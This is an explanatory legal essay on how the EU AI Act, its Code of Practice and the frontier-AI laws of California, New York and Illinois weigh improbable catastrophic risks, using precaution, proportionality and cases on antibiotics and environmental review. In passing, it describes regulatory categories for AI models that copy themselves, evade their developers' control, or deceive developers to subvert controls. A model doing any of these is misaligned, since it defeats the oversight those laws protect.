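# Assessing improbable catastrophes: how the law weighs severity against low probability in the duties of AI developers

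## What the law means by risk, precaution and proportionality

Since 2024, several legislatures have put new duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. They must look for ways a model could contribute to a very large harm, such as a biological attack or a loss of human control over AI, and explain how they limit the danger. There is little or no record of harms that large. The legal ideas that apply to them, including risk, precaution, proportionality and legal certainty, are older than the AI laws, and lawyers developed much of their content through work on chemicals, medicines and food.

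A developer is about to release a model. Its assessors think the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of contributing to an event that kills a million people. Must the law require the developer to act?

The legal meaning of risk depends first on who the developer is. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Its heaviest duties for these models concern "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on those duties assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement on the page of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In the United States, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025)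 covers "frontier developers", which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as the developers of the most powerful and expensive models, who use an extraordinary amount of computing power. The act concerns "catastrophic risk", a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm above a stated size, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

### Hazard, probability and severity

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is anything that could cause harm, from a risk, which also takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A tank of chlorine is a hazard, and so is a model's ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of the probability that a harm occurs and its severity.

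The Act does not explain how to combine probability and severity. The obvious reading is to multiply them, which gives an average of ten deaths a year in the case above, but the definition does not require this. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, discuss several other readings, including sorting risks by severity before considering probability. They find no official method in documents ranging from the Act's original impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines. They write mainly about AI systems in particular uses, such as hiring or policing, but the definition applies throughout the Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, rewrote one definition in Article 3 and added two, but did not change the definition of "risk".

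More detailed guidance has not filled this gap. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a Safety and Security chapter, here called the Code, which offers providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk. They may express the result as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. Using formats from the Code's own examples, one developer could file the million-death case as "critical", another as "unlikely" in probability and "high" in severity, and a third as a range of percentages for probability and a range of euros for severity. A regulator who received the three filings would have trouble telling which developer had found the greatest risk.

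"Probability" also needs care, because it always refers to a particular event. In an example from Gasiola and colleagues, a 40 percent chance of rain may mean that it rained at some point on 40 percent of similar days, or that rain will fall for about 40 percent of today, in which case some rain is nearly certain. The assessors' figure of 1 in 100,000 is for one model over one year. If people hold a billion conversations with the model in that year, the figure is about 1 in 100 trillion per conversation. For ten such models over ten years, it is roughly 1 in 1,000. All of these numbers are correct, but a developer who is free to pick among them can make the same model's risk look negligible or alarming. Gasiola and colleagues call that kind of choice "risk hacking".

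Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, including its scale and whether it could be reversed. The AI Act doesn't define severity, but its list of "serious incidents" includes the "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, so permanence evidently matters. Severity can be very hard to measure when the harm is to privacy or free expression, which have no natural unit. A million deaths is clearly severe, even if people disagree about how to compare it with other losses, so nearly all the difficulty in the example comes from the 1 in 100,000 probability.

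### Known odds and uncertainty

If a wheel has 100,000 slots and one is red, red is improbable, but the odds are known, and anyone who doubts them can inspect the wheel or keep spinning it. Road deaths are nearly as easy to estimate, because a country that has counted them for decades can predict next year's total fairly well.

The assessors' figure has no such backing. No model has ever contributed to a million deaths, so the figure has to rest on a chain of judgments about how much a model would help an attacker, how many people would want that help, and how often they would fail for unrelated reasons. Another competent team could reach a figure a hundred times higher or lower. From here on, "uncertainty" means that nobody can estimate the probability of a harm with confidence.

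Statisticians call the randomness of the wheel "aleatoric" uncertainty and doubt about the odds themselves "epistemic" uncertainty. Gasiola and colleagues note that statisticians disagree about how epistemic uncertainty should enter an estimate. A frequentist, who estimates probabilities from observed frequencies, may put the chance of a never-observed event at zero, while a Bayesian, who starts from a prior estimate, puts it above zero. Even assessors who agree on a range can report its cautious end or its optimistic end, and the AI Act's definition of risk does not specify which end to use.

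Low probability and uncertainty raise different legal questions, but they are easily confused because catastrophic harms often involve both. If the 1 in 100,000 were as well established as the odds on the wheel, the only question would be whether society should accept a known risk of that size. The precautionary principle is meant for cases where the probability is uncertain.

### Weak and strong precaution

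The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It provides that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. In effect, it denies governments one excuse for waiting to act on a serious threat, which is that the science is unfinished.

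Principle 15 covers only serious or irreversible threats and cost-effective measures, and states apply the approach "according to their capabilities". It is addressed to states and concerns the environment. If it were applied to the example, it would stop a regulator from ignoring the million deaths merely because the assessors' figure is uncertain, but it would not determine which measure the regulator should choose.

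The strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a January 1998 conference at Wingspread, convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN). SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records 32 participants, including treaty negotiators, activists and scientists. They complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt. In their statement, they called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They also wrote that the activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

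The statement drops Rio's qualifiers, so the harm need not be serious or irreversible and the measures need not be cost-effective. It does not specify what the proponent has to prove, but according to the announcement SEHN published with it, those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". A developer whose own assessors report a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths cannot do that. Under this version, the developer must act or hold the model back, and the hard question becomes how small the chance must be before anyone may call the model safe.

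EU law uses a version somewhere between the two. The *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes the problem as balancing the freedom of individuals and industry against the need to reduce risk. The principle applies when scientific data do not permit a complete evaluation of a risk, and authorities may then go as far as ordering a product off the market, according to EUR-Lex's summary, *The precautionary principle*. In a press release that year, the European Commission denied that precaution means accepting only zero risk, and gave the principle a scope far wider than the environment. According to EMFs.info's extracts from the Communication's summary, authorities should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review their measures when new data arrive. Measures should also be capable of assigning responsibility for producing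 the missing evidence. This last condition resembles Wingspread's burden of proof but is narrower, because a company may have to supply the evidence without having to prove that its product is harmless.

The signatories of the Code recognize the "important role" of the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go much further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that the principle already obliges states to regulate against human extinction by AI, even though scientists do not agree on its probability. They acknowledge that the principle's exact legal contours remain in dispute. The obligation would fall on states, so it would normally affect a developer only through whatever law a state then passed.

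### Proportionality and legal certainty

Proportionality limits what an authority may demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) sets out the EU test, which binds regulators. A measure must be suitable, meaning that it achieves its purpose to at least a minimal degree. It must be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work equally well. And it must be balanced, meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

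Suppose a town wants to stop cars from hitting children outside a school. Closing the street to traffic all year would be suitable, but it would probably fail on necessity, since closing it for half an hour each morning and afternoon would protect the children about as well. Even the short closure might fail on balance if ambulances had no other way to reach the hospital.

Proportionality can also increase a developer's obligations. The Code's signatories accept that their assessments and safeguards should be proportionate to the systemic risk, so a developer with a more dangerous model has to examine it more closely and document more. Whether proportionality increases or reduces the obligations, applying it requires knowing roughly how large the risk is.

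Legal certainty is the requirement that rules be clear enough for people to know what they must do. On the school street, a driver who sees a sign reading "30" knows what the law requires, but one who sees "Drive at a speed suited to the danger" may only find out in court. The vaguer sign does have an advantage over the fixed limit, because it covers fog and ice.

The AI Act treats some AI systems as high-risk because they are "safety components" of a product. In the recitals to the Digital Omnibus, the European Union conceded that the original definition of that term was not clear enough for providers to work out whether their systems qualified. The legislature therefore tied a component's "safety function" to an intended purpose of preventing or mitigating risks to health and safety. It could clarify the definition this way because providers know what their systems are for, but rewriting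 a definition would not give anyone the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Why the principles pull apart

The model's assessors might admit that the true chance of catastrophe could lie anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million per year, while the regulator is considering a six-month delay for further testing. Few people would call that delay excessive if the chance were 1 in 1,000, but it would look hard to defend at 1 in 10 million, particularly if the model would be doing useful medical research in the meantime. The harm is equally severe in both cases, but the balancing test gives opposite answers because it also depends on the probability, which the assessors don't know.

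Weak precaution does not supply that quantity. It forbids the regulator to postpone cost-effective measures until the range narrows, but judging cost-effectiveness takes some idea of how much harm a measure would prevent. Necessity also becomes harder to assess, because showing that a lighter precaution would work equally well means comparing how two safeguards perform against an event that nobody has observed. Mougan and colleagues find the comparison difficult even for tests of a model's hacking ability, which people can run side by side, and conclude that striking the balance ultimately takes a "normative judgment" as well as science. Strong precaution avoids the need for the missing quantity by making the developer prove safety, but the developer then needs to know what would count as proof.

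Legislators can give developers that kind of clarity, but a clear rule may fit some models badly. A ban on models above some amount of training computation would be easy to follow, but it would catch harmless models and miss dangerous small ones. An instruction to take "appropriate" measures can fit each model, but the developer may learn what was appropriate only when a regulator objects. The Code is mostly flexible. It requires a safety margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" without giving a figure, and its commitments are meant to be read in light of their purpose, so that they stay useful as AI changes. This is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but it makes it harder for the companies that sign the Code to predict what their commitments will require.

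Mougan and colleagues propose a partial solution. Evaluators would begin with cheap, simple tests and move to more expensive ones only if the results were inconclusive or worrying. They would stop once they had adequate confidence in their estimate of the risk, and precaution would count in favor of continuing. The scheme looks strongest where a model clearly fails the simple tests, because a model that cannot do an easy version of a task is unlikely to manage the real one. It is harder to apply when a model passes, because more realistic tests would show more about what the model can do but would not create a record of million-death events from which to estimate a probability. The developer would also still need to know how much confidence is adequate.

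## Establishing which duty applies and how precautionary it is

How sure a developer must be, and about which harms, depends on where it offers its model. From January 1, 2027, a company with one of the most capable models will have duties under four laws if it does business in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. EU law requires the company to reduce the danger, while the state laws mostly require it to publish and follow its own method for dealing with the danger.

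### The European duty

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the experts who led the drafting of the Code warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

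Under Article 55, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's page *Article 55*, a provider must report serious incidents, protect its model with adequate cybersecurity, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". For a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of contributing to a million deaths, this last duty matters most. The provider has to reduce the risk as well as study it, and the word "possible" suggests that it cannot wait until the harm is probable.

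The Act defines systemic risk in Article 3(65) without specifying a number of deaths. The definition covers harm to people's fundamental rights, to public health, safety or security, or to society in general, if the harm can spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer through the companies that build on its model. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, gives examples. They include models that make it easier to develop biological weapons, models that copy themselves, the spread of discriminatory content, and an event that starts a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city". A systemic risk can therefore be very large, but it need not involve any deaths.

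For likelihood, the definition requires effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable". An effect can be foreseeable without being likely. A town on a river can foresee a once-in-a-century flood, although nobody expects it this year. By the same reasoning, a million deaths could be foreseeable at a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the provider does not escape the duty just because the probability is low.

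On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine these providers. Under Article 101, a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

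The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission call on the provider to add safeguards. It can also call on the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A substantiated concern requires much less than proof that the harm will happen, so this power is precautionary in the traditional sense that a public authority can act before the science is complete. It is unclear whether an estimate of 1 in 100,000 would count as substantiated if it were based on expert judgment, with no record of past events.

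### One American definition in three states

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in nearly identical words. California's enacted text, found in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident".

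The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight; doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

A million deaths from an engineered pathogen would easily meet this definition. If a model gave engineers bad advice about a dam and the dam burst, killing 5,000 people, the disaster would probably fall outside it, because a mistaken recommendation is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. A hundred separate attacks that killed 40 people each would also fall outside it, since no single attack kills more than 50 people. The EU definition could cover both cases if the danger were specific to the most advanced models, because it has no closed list of ways the harm can arise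 and does not consider each incident separately.

The American figure is also a threshold, so once a possible harm exceeds 50 deaths, the definition gives a million deaths no more weight than 51. Severity brings a risk within the law but does not appear to lower the likelihood the law requires, unless a court reads "material" as covering both severity and likelihood.

None of the three statutes defines "foreseeable" or "material", but they seem to cover less probable harms than New York's original bill would have. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, that bill set a narrower standard, applying only where harm was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. An event with odds of 1 in 100,000 can be a foreseeable risk, but it would be hard to call it a probable consequence.

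### What the states require

All three states regulate "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

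In California, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects the model from theft. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

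Under one of the reporting duties, developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, even if no one is hurt. The duty applies if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Most incident-reporting rules are triggered by an injury, so this one gives the state an unusually early warning.

The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That amount is one thousandth of the damage that makes a risk catastrophic, and at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty applies only to large developers. A small laboratory with an equally dangerous model owes some of the same duties but does not face this penalty if it neglects them.

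New York reached a similar law less directly. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal alert. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Applying that test would have required weighing the severity of a harm against its probability and the model's benefits. The amendment repealed the original text, and the replacement in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains no such prohibition.

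The remaining law resembles California's, with closer supervision. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and they pay for the office's work. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for a repeated violation.

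Illinois adopted its law in July 2026, after the state's House of Representatives passed it by 110 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law borrows most of its obligations from the other two states but adds an annual independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as a notable difference from both. It takes effect in January 2027, but some duties, including the audit, start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements and assesses the developer's internal controls, but does not have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

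| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Who must comply | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Frontier developers, above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California |
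| Size of harm | No figure; negative effects that "can be propagated at scale" | "more than 50 people" dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident" | Same as California | Same as California |
| Likelihood | "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects | "foreseeable and material risk" | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main duty | Evaluate the model; "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks"; secure the model | Publish a framework and comply with it; publish summaries of risk assessments | As in California, with a framework "in detail" and a disclosure statement | As in California, with an annual audit and a disclosure statement |
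| Incident reports | "without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risks | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risks |
| Maximum penalty for the main duties | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

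### How the Code turns the European duty into a procedure

Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not explain how, so the Code sets out a procedure. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a European harmonised standard must show the Commission some other adequate way of meeting its duties.

The Code's full process has four steps, which a signatory must complete at least before placing a model on the market. In the European Commission's text, the first step is to identify the systemic risks. The company lists risks, adds certain ones that the Code specifies, and writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm. For the million-death case, a scenario might describe a novice using the model to plan the production of a pathogen.

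The second step is to analyze each risk. The company gathers outside evidence, such as incident records and expert interviews, and tests what the model can do. It then models how the harm would unfold and estimates its probability and severity. Monitoring after release adds new information to the analysis.

Next the company decides whether the risks are acceptable, using the criteria in its framework, with a safety margin. If they are, it may proceed. Otherwise, the fourth step is to add safeguards and start again from identification. Starting over makes sense because a safeguard can change how an attack would work. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens might lead an attacker to split one dangerous question into twenty harmless-looking ones, and the second round should include that scenario.

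Between full rounds, signatories run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as when training reaches a given amount of computation. They must reassess their framework every 12 months after release, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it has become inadequate. A near miss involving another company's similar model can provide those grounds.

The most precautionary part of this procedure is that a signatory may proceed only after it has determined that the risks are acceptable, so an inconclusive analysis does not permit it to release the model. The Wingspread statement also put the burden of proof on the person who wants to go ahead. Under the Code, though, the company chooses the standard of proof, subject to the Commission's oversight, and is the first to decide whether it has met that standard.

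### Precaution and proportionality as recitals

The Code names the precautionary principle only in its opening recitals. In recital (g), signatories recognize the principle's role where scientific data are incomplete, and accept that they should therefore extrapolate from current adoption rates and the path of research and development when they identify systemic risks.

Suppose a model can complete 10 percent of the steps in a dangerous laboratory task, up from 5 percent for the version six months earlier. A company that followed recital (g) would consider that the score could reach 20 percent in six months and 40 percent in a year, and that the number of users might grow too. If it looked only at today's score, it might leave the risk off its list. Trends can mislead, and two data points make a weak one, but extrapolation lets assessors say something about a danger before there is any record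 of it.

Some of the Code's commitments that are worded as binding work the same way. In its framework, a company must estimate when it will build a model that passes the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. It can give the estimates as ranges or probability distributions, and it must justify them and state its uncertainties.

Recital (g), however, links extrapolation only to identifying risks and gives no instruction on what to do when the resulting probability could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. Recital (a) is arguably more demanding, although it does not mention precaution. It recognizes that signatories will often have to use at least state-of-the-art measures unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. This puts the burden of removing doubt on the company that wants to use the less advanced method.

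The rule that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk comes from recital (c), but a company can't fully apply it until it has examined the risk. If the lighter tests show no danger, proportionality may be a reason to stop there, while precaution is a reason to look further. The recitals don't establish which principle takes priority.

Recitals (c) and (g) differ in their legal footing. Recital (c) cites Article 56(2)(d) of the AI Act, which requires codes of practice to provide for assessment measures that are proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability, while recital (g) cites no authority. The AI Act does not name the precautionary principle in Article 55, in its definition of systemic risk or in recital 110, although its language about possible and foreseeable harms leaves plenty of room for precaution.

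A recital carries limited weight even in binding legislation. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that the preamble to a legal act has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions. The Code is voluntary, and its objectives include a warning that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission would find it very difficult to fine a company for violating recital (g) alone.

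Recital (g) could still matter indirectly, because the Code's commitments are meant to be read in light of their purpose. If the Commission argued that an "appropriate" set of scenarios should include a catastrophe that has never been observed, and a signatory disagreed, the recital would support the Commission. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take account of commitments made in codes of practice when it sets a fine.

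### A public principle in private hands

The larger change concerns who applies the principle. Precaution in EU law has mainly guided public authorities, as in the Commission's Communication of 2000. In *Artegodan*, a 2002 case about slimming drugs, the EU's General Court described the principle as requiring "competent authorities" to take appropriate measures. The principle gives these authorities a justification for restricting somebody else's freedom before they have full proof.

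A developer needs no such justification to hold back its own product, and can cancel a release over a vague worry or for no reason at all. When the Code brings the precautionary principle into the company's own assessment, the principle can therefore be useful only as a constraint, which stops the company from treating missing evidence as evidence of safety.

Proportionality also works differently when the company makes the first judgment. When a regulator orders a recall, proportionality protects the company against an excessive burden, and a court can check the regulator's reasoning. Under the Code, the company first decides how much testing its model deserves, and it has a commercial reason to prefer less. It can present a biased judgment as proportionate, so the bias may not be obvious. The main check is the report that a signatory must send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission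 that supervises these models, justifying in detail why the risks are acceptable. If the Commission disagrees, it can use its own powers, and precaution and proportionality then return to their usual roles.

The practical argument for this arrangement is that the company knows its model best and can act before release, while an authority may learn of a danger only later. But a principle designed to help a cautious regulator overrule a confident company is weaker when that company is the one applying it.

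### Disclosure in the United States

The American laws also mention precaution and proportionality in their preliminary parts. The findings in the Californian text at AGORA express concern about systems developed without "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". They add that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", a phrase that does not separately mention the probability of those risks. New York's amendment contains almost the same language. The language does not create a duty that the attorney general can enforce in either state.

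The enforceable duties depend on what the developer writes. Two companies with the model from the running example could write different frameworks. The first allows release if the estimated chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 per year, while the second requires a chance below 1 in a million. If the estimate is 1 in 100,000, the first company may release the model and the second may not. Both can comply with the law, but if both release the model, only the second risks a penalty for breaking its own framework. A company that worries about penalties therefore has a reason to promise less or to make its promises less precise.

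*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the basic design of California's law. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench bad policies and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. California responds by letting companies design their own risk management, requiring them to disclose the evidence behind it, and giving public bodies the means to verify what they disclose. Ziosi et al. see the law as a first step that will inform later policies.

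This is a reasonable response to uncertainty if the missing evidence will arrive in time. Disclosure can reveal that models are getting better at a dangerous task, or that one company's safeguards keep failing. But if a state waits for a record of million-death events, it will act too late. Publication creates some pressure, since outsiders can compare the two frameworks in the example and ask why one company tolerates a thousand times more risk than the other. The statutes also ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, but none of these measures sets a legal limit on the risk itself.

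Congress may change the arrangement. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would block states from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

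Senate negotiators were considering a stronger duty in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft, first reported by Reuters, that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unknown how likely harm would have to be to justify a block. The power to block releases would bring American law much closer to precaution by a public authority. California's act already provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

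### The argument that states must regulate

Legislatures chose to create all of these duties and could repeal them. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law leaves states less freedom to choose. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, each of which supplies something the other lacks.

Human rights treaties oblige states to protect life as well as to refrain from taking it. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, wrote in 2018 that this duty extends to "reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private parties. Druzin and colleagues argue from the precautionary principle that scientific disagreement about the probability of human extinction from AI cannot excuse inaction by states, because the harm would be irreversible. They regard precaution as a general principle of international law,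 which binds states even where no treaty on the subject mentions it.

The combination has some precedent. In the same 2018 document, the Human Rights Committee told states to pay due regard to the precautionary approach when environmental damage threatens life. Druzin and colleagues extend that reasoning to AI.

One weakness of this argument is that the precautionary principle may not bind states generally. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether it had become a general principle of international law. In 2011 an international chamber that deals with seabed mining described a "trend" toward making it part of customary law, which suggests that it was not yet fully part of that law. Most of the support for it comes from environmental disputes. If the principle does not bind states generally, the argument has to rest on the right to life alone, and a government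 can again dispute that the threat is foreseeable.

Climate litigation shows how much the strength of the evidence could matter. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by doing too little about climate change. The judges could rely on decades of measurements and a broad scientific consensus. In a similar case about extinction by AI, a court would have expert warnings and contested forecasts instead. Precaution is meant to address this gap in evidence, but judges may hesitate to rely on it so heavily.

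Patients who would die while a useful medical model was delayed also have a right to life. Supporters of the argument can answer that a society can recover from a delay but not from extinction. But without some lower limit on probability, that answer would justify almost any restriction on almost any technology.

A duty to regulate does not determine which regulation is enough. A state with no rules would be in the weakest position, but either California's disclosure law or the EU's duty to mitigate might satisfy the obligation. The duty would also be difficult to enforce in the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. When the United States ratified the treaty in 1992, it declared that the treaty's substantive articles were not self-executing, which generally prevents people from suing on them directly in American courts.

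## Deciding which improbable harms must be assessed

A developer that tried to assess every imaginable disaster would have little time left for the scenarios that deserve testing. The AI Act therefore covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects, and the American statutes cover "foreseeable and material" risks. None of these laws defines how much evidence makes a harm foreseeable when it has never happened.

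Judges and regulators have already had to decide which improbable harms must be assessed, in disputes over antibiotics, nuclear plants and a particle accelerator. They have mostly treated the probability of a harm separately from the quality of the reasons for fearing it. More severe harms must be examined even at lower probabilities, but severity does not make up for bad reasons. In the running example, the possibility of a million deaths can justify studying a 1 in 100,000 chance, but the assessors still have to explain how the deaths could happen.

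### Antibiotics in animal feed

Virginiamycin is an antibiotic that farmers used to add to feed in small doses because it made pigs and poultry grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people. Related drugs could then stop working for patients whom other antibiotics no longer helped.

Denmark banned the additive virginiamycin in January 1998. In July, the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition reviewed the Danish evidence and found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council of the EU still withdrew the authorization for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in December. Pfizer, the only company that made virginiamycin, sued. *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), the Spanish text of the Tribunal de Primera Instancia's judgment, records that Spanish associations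 of pig and cattle farmers took Pfizer's side.

Pfizer first asked the court to suspend the ban while the case continued. The court's president refused in 1999, and two findings were enough for this temporary decision. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, he found that a spread of resistance into human medicine could not be ruled out and that the consequences would be "very serious".

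The final judgment, in which the EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) upheld the ban in September 2002, required more (Times Higher Education, *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, 2002). *Precautionary Principle*, a case note, quotes the court's two limits. Authorities do not need "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk", but they may not act on a "purely hypothetical" view of the risk or on "mere conjecture" that no scientific work has confirmed. They may therefore act on a risk that the science available at the time adequately supports but does not fully prove.

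Virginiamycin qualified because scientists had good evidence for most of the causal chain. They had found resistant bacteria in farm animals, and they knew that bacteria can pass resistance genes to each other. They had not shown that resistance moved from animals to people often enough to harm patients. The court allowed the authorities to act before that harm occurred. It also allowed them to depart from their own scientific committee's advice, as long as they gave reasons of a comparable scientific standard.

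The court said that authorities first needed a risk that was more than conjecture. They should then consider how serious the effects would be and whether they could be reversed when deciding how much risk is unacceptable.

Marjolein van Asselt and Ellen Vos criticized the judgment in *The Precautionary Principle and the Uncertainty Paradox* (2006), arguing that courts acknowledge scientific uncertainty and then expect science to settle the matter. The criticism is partly fair, since the judgment doesn't specify how much support is "adequate". Still, the case rules out arguing, as an AI developer or a regulator might, that an unproven harm can be ignored or that an imaginable harm is enough to justify precautions.

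*Pfizer* was about when an authority may ban a product. Studying a harm is far less burdensome than a ban, so evidence too weak to justify withdrawing an AI model might still be enough to require its developer to investigate. American environmental law is a closer comparison because the main duty it imposes is to study harms.

### The American rule on remote catastrophes

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires US federal agencies to publish a detailed statement of the environmental effects of major actions. An agency that has properly studied a project's effects may go ahead even if the project is harmful. Like NEPA, California's AI law relies on disclosure.

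In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a body in the President's office, told agencies that if they could not obtain important information but wanted to proceed, they had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was. But an agency could always imagine a worse case. An agency studying the collapse of a dam could add an earthquake, then a storm on the same night, then a telephone network failure that stops the evacuation.

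CEQ's 1983 draft guidance suggested that the rule should apply only to harms above a minimum probability. Critics objected that this would weaken the study of improbable but severe harms, so CEQ withdrew the draft and turned to the quality of the evidence instead. Its final rule, published in the Federal Register (1986), dropped the worst-case analysis, which CEQ thought could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation".

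Under the new rule, "reasonably foreseeable" impacts included those with "catastrophic consequences, even if their probability of occurrence is low" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Cost-benefit analysis*, 2012). The analysis needed the support of "credible scientific evidence" and could not rest on "pure conjecture". It also had to stay within the "rule of reason", a principle judges developed to keep common sense in environmental reviews.

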